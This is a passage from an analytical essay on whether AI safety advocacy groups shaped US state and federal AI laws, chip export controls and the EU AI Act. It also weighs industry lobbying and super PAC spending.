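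Bores originally asked for a safety plan, an outside review of the plan, whistleblower protections, and reports of serious incidents. The outside review and whistleblower protections were dropped before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). His office thought existing labor law protected most whistleblowers. The bill still banned companies from releasing models they had found to be unreasonably dangerous and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations.

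Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the whole text with a near copy of California's SB 53. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes how the sponsors won some of it back. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days, and describe their precautions in detail, and a new state office oversees them. But the act lost its ban on releasing dangerous models, and the maximum fine fell to $3 million. Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025 and the agreed changes in March 2026. They take effect in January 2027.

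SB 53 therefore affected New York in two opposite ways. After it passed, insiders thought Hochul was unlikely to veto the RAISE Act outright, but it also gave her a weaker text to substitute. If she would have signed something anyway, the groups behind SB 53 may have weakened New York's law. A text search would still count the language copied from SB 53 as a success for them.

Industry lobbying may also have weakened the law. The American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York that year and spent over $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other bills. The final law was closer to what the industry wanted than to the bill that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported in a poll. However, Hochul had her own reason. She wrote in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate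 specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Matching California also made the rules simpler for companies.

### Illinois and outside audits

Illinois passed SB 315 in May 2026, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. It mostly follows the other two laws, but from 2028 large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether a company follows the law and its own published plan, not whether the plan is good enough to prevent a catastrophe.

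The Secure AI Project campaigned for the audits. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, told WIRED that AI companies "grade their own homework" (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*). Trade associations including TechNet and NetChoice objected, partly because no established standards or accredited auditors existed. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that legislators kept the audit clause and clarified it in response to concerns from the Secure AI Project, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency.

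The Illinois bill is the best evidence from the three states that a new group changed a law's content. The Secure AI Project asked for an audit clause that California and New York had both dropped, and legislators kept it over the objections of most of the industry's lobbyists. But Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill, and Daniel Didech, its House sponsor, said he was comfortable with the audits after legislators looked into whether firms could carry them out. Illinois would probably have passed some version of the California law without the Secure AI Project, particularly since OpenAI had told WIRED that it now wanted a series of similar state laws.

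| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, as first passed | RAISE, final | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing very dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yes | No | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | Share of training cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |

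*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, suggests that New York's AI bill lost its audit requirement during months of negotiations under industry influence. MultiState's comparison of the bill's versions shows that the requirement was removed before the bill reached Governor Hochul, so her rewrite was not the cause.

California returned to the subject in September 2026 with SB 813, which lets the state approve independent organizations to evaluate AI systems. Companies don't have to use these organizations, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The paper cites a poll in which 86 percent of Americans wanted mandatory independent safety standards even if AI development slowed down. Public support seems to have made it easier to pass a law, but to have had much less effect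 on how strict the law was.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

Federal law could override all these state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Encode says it was "instrumental in rallying opposition" because it led five open letters representing more than 150 organizations and 850 parents.

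Despite the lopsided vote, the moratorium's supporters had been close to a deal the night before. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed on a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main backer in the Senate. She then withdrew, saying it didn't do enough to protect children and artists. After the deal collapsed, senators had little reason to support a losing proposal, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

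Encode's letter from parents fits the reason Blackburn gave, but so do the efforts of older child-safety groups and of the music industry, which is powerful in Tennessee. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties had also objected, and a Republican senator has more reason to listen to them than to a youth organization. Encode probably made the opposition broader and better organized, but most of it would have existed anyway.

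After the moratorium was blocked, congressional leaders tried and failed to add a similar ban to the annual defense bill late in 2025. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order like this generally can't override a state law without an act of Congress, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order.

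The next serious attempt was a bipartisan draft released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, require audits of the largest AI companies twice a year. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Labor unions and consumer advocates also objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

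Much of the resistance to federal moves against state AI laws now comes from established organizations. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, founded in 1994, has contested every such move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

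Because Congress keeps trying to override state laws, even a small effect on each attempt can add up. Suppose it makes four attempts, and each has a 25 percent chance of success without the new groups and a 15 percent chance with them. The chance that state laws survive all four attempts is 32 percent without the groups ($0.75^4$) and 52 percent with them ($0.85^4$).

### Chip export controls

New organizations can also influence federal agencies. The best example in AI policy is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that began in January 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips.

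Several of CSET's staff moved to the White House after the 2020 election. Jason Matheny, its founding director, worked there on technology and national security, as did Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan. In 2020 Khan had written a paper with Carrick Flynn on how to keep China dependent on imported chips. They argued that China could not build advanced chip factories if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands refused to sell it the necessary equipment.

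The 2022 equipment rules closely resemble this proposal, but the chip rules stopped China from importing the best AI chips, while the paper's strategy was to keep China relying on imports. CSET's published work is therefore much better evidence of influence on the equipment rules than on the chip rules, though Khan and his colleagues may have changed their minds once they were in government.

The US government was already moving in this direction. The first Trump administration had persuaded the Dutch to withhold the most advanced chipmaking machines from China and had cut off the Chinese company Huawei from many chips. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The commission was not fully independent of the new organizations, though, because Matheny was one of its members.

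Three weeks before the rules came out, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough, and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". This official reasoning explains why the administration wanted controls, but not who worked out which of the many machines in a chip factory to restrict. Few people outside the industry knew enough to do that in 2019, and chip companies had little reason to help the government limit their own sales.

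CSET therefore offered officials something they would have had trouble finding elsewhere. Its most likely effect was to make the rules better targeted and perhaps to bring them forward by a year or two. But some of its staff might have reached the White House without it, since Chhabra, for example, had worked there under President Obama.

The controls on chips have changed repeatedly. The Biden administration tightened them in 2023 and 2024 and extended licensing to most of the world in January 2025. The Trump administration dropped the worldwide system in May 2025 and later allowed Nvidia to sell China a weaker chip, the H20. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider case by case whether to allow sales of the more powerful H200, but not Nvidia's best chips. The limits on equipment, which CSET had argued for most clearly, changed much less.

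### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months. Ben Buchanan, another former CSET researcher, was one of the officials who worked on it. The order required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

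A group that helped write the order could claim credit for about a year of reporting. But the threshold of $10^{26}$ calculations lasted longer than the order, because SB 1047 adopted it and all three state laws still use it. In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on frontier AI, setting up a voluntary government review of new models, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Parts of an idea can return after a president revokes the rule that contained it, but by then it is very hard to tell who deserves credit.

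### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, and similar groups sometimes get credit for extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, regulated AI by its use, for example in hiring or medical devices, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models.

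The order of events is consistent with the claim:

- In August 2021 the institute asked the EU to cover general-purpose systems.
- In November 2021 a draft from the EU's member states mentioned them for the first time, but largely to exempt their developers.
- In May 2022 a new draft, written under France's presidency of the EU Council, gave the developers duties of their own.
- In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT.
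- In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for stricter rules on these models, and negotiators agreed on the final law that December.

The French draft came six months before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't explain it. Someone had already convinced officials that the first draft had a gap. The institute was one of the first to point it out, but academics and digital rights groups also criticized the draft. OpenAI's GPT-3 had also shown in 2020 that one model could do many different tasks. The November 2021 text also counts against the claim, because it did nearly the opposite of what the institute wanted.

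Even if the groups were decisive in 2022, their effect on the final law may have been small. Parliament had not yet voted when ChatGPT became famous, and it would almost certainly have added rules for general-purpose models in 2023 even without the groups' work. The earlier work may have given negotiators a better text to start from.

The groups had another opportunity in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with voluntary codes. European AI companies such as Mistral supported them. Safety groups, digital rights groups and many researchers campaigned against the change, and the binding rules survived, with extra duties for the most powerful models. Parliament had also refused to drop the binding rules, so it is hard to tell whether the campaign mattered. The rules have applied since August 2025.

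### The industry's super PACs

Opponents of AI regulation have also created new organizations, which have much more money than those of its supporters. Leading the Future, a super PAC, began in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The industry's super PACs and separate groups funded by Meta have more than $180 million combined. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

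Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. Its founders hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost her primary for a US Senate seat in California. The next year Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of digital currency.

But Porter was already behind in a difficult race, and Trump's election also made a crypto law more likely. Win rates are weak evidence too, because super PACs can choose candidates who are likely to win anyway.

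A super PAC might have more influence by frightening legislators than by defeating them. If so, their votes should reflect it. Nine months after the super PAC Leading the Future began, no member of the Illinois House voted against the strongest AI safety law in the country. This is some evidence against a general fear of the super PACs, though OpenAI's support made it a safe vote. The effect may be greater in Congress, where the super PACs direct their money and where a legislator can quietly decline to sponsor a bill. There is little direct evidence either way.

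### Whether the safety groups serve Anthropic

The industry's supporters often say that the safety groups are not independent. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In this view, the groups and the company want rules that hinder Anthropic's competitors.

Some of the connections between Open Philanthropy, the Center for AI Safety and Anthropic are real. Pirate Wires reports that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy by the time of SB 1047. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and now works for the company.

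The groups reply that they want rules for every leading company, including Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave up AI company shares worth about $20 million after critics called them a conflict of interest, according to Astral Codex Ten. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode about any links to Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Encode said that Musk did not fund it and called the subpoena an attempt to intimidate a critic.

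The best test of whether these groups are fronts for Anthropic is what they do when they disagree with it. The sponsors of SB 1047 backed a stricter bill than Anthropic would accept, and the company viewed it more favorably only after legislators changed it. A front group would be unlikely to do this. The laws are also a poor way to keep out new competitors, because the strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. However, SB 53 largely wrote into law promises that the biggest companies had already made, so complying cost less for a company that was already keeping them, as Anthropic says it was.

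A funder can also influence a group without giving it orders. If donors who worry about catastrophic risks pay for most AI policy work, there will be more bills about those risks and fewer about other issues, such as AI in hiring, even if everyone involved is sincere. Shared aims also make it harder to assign credit. In Illinois, the Secure AI Project and Anthropic wanted much the same law, and the company might have got most of it without the nonprofit's help.
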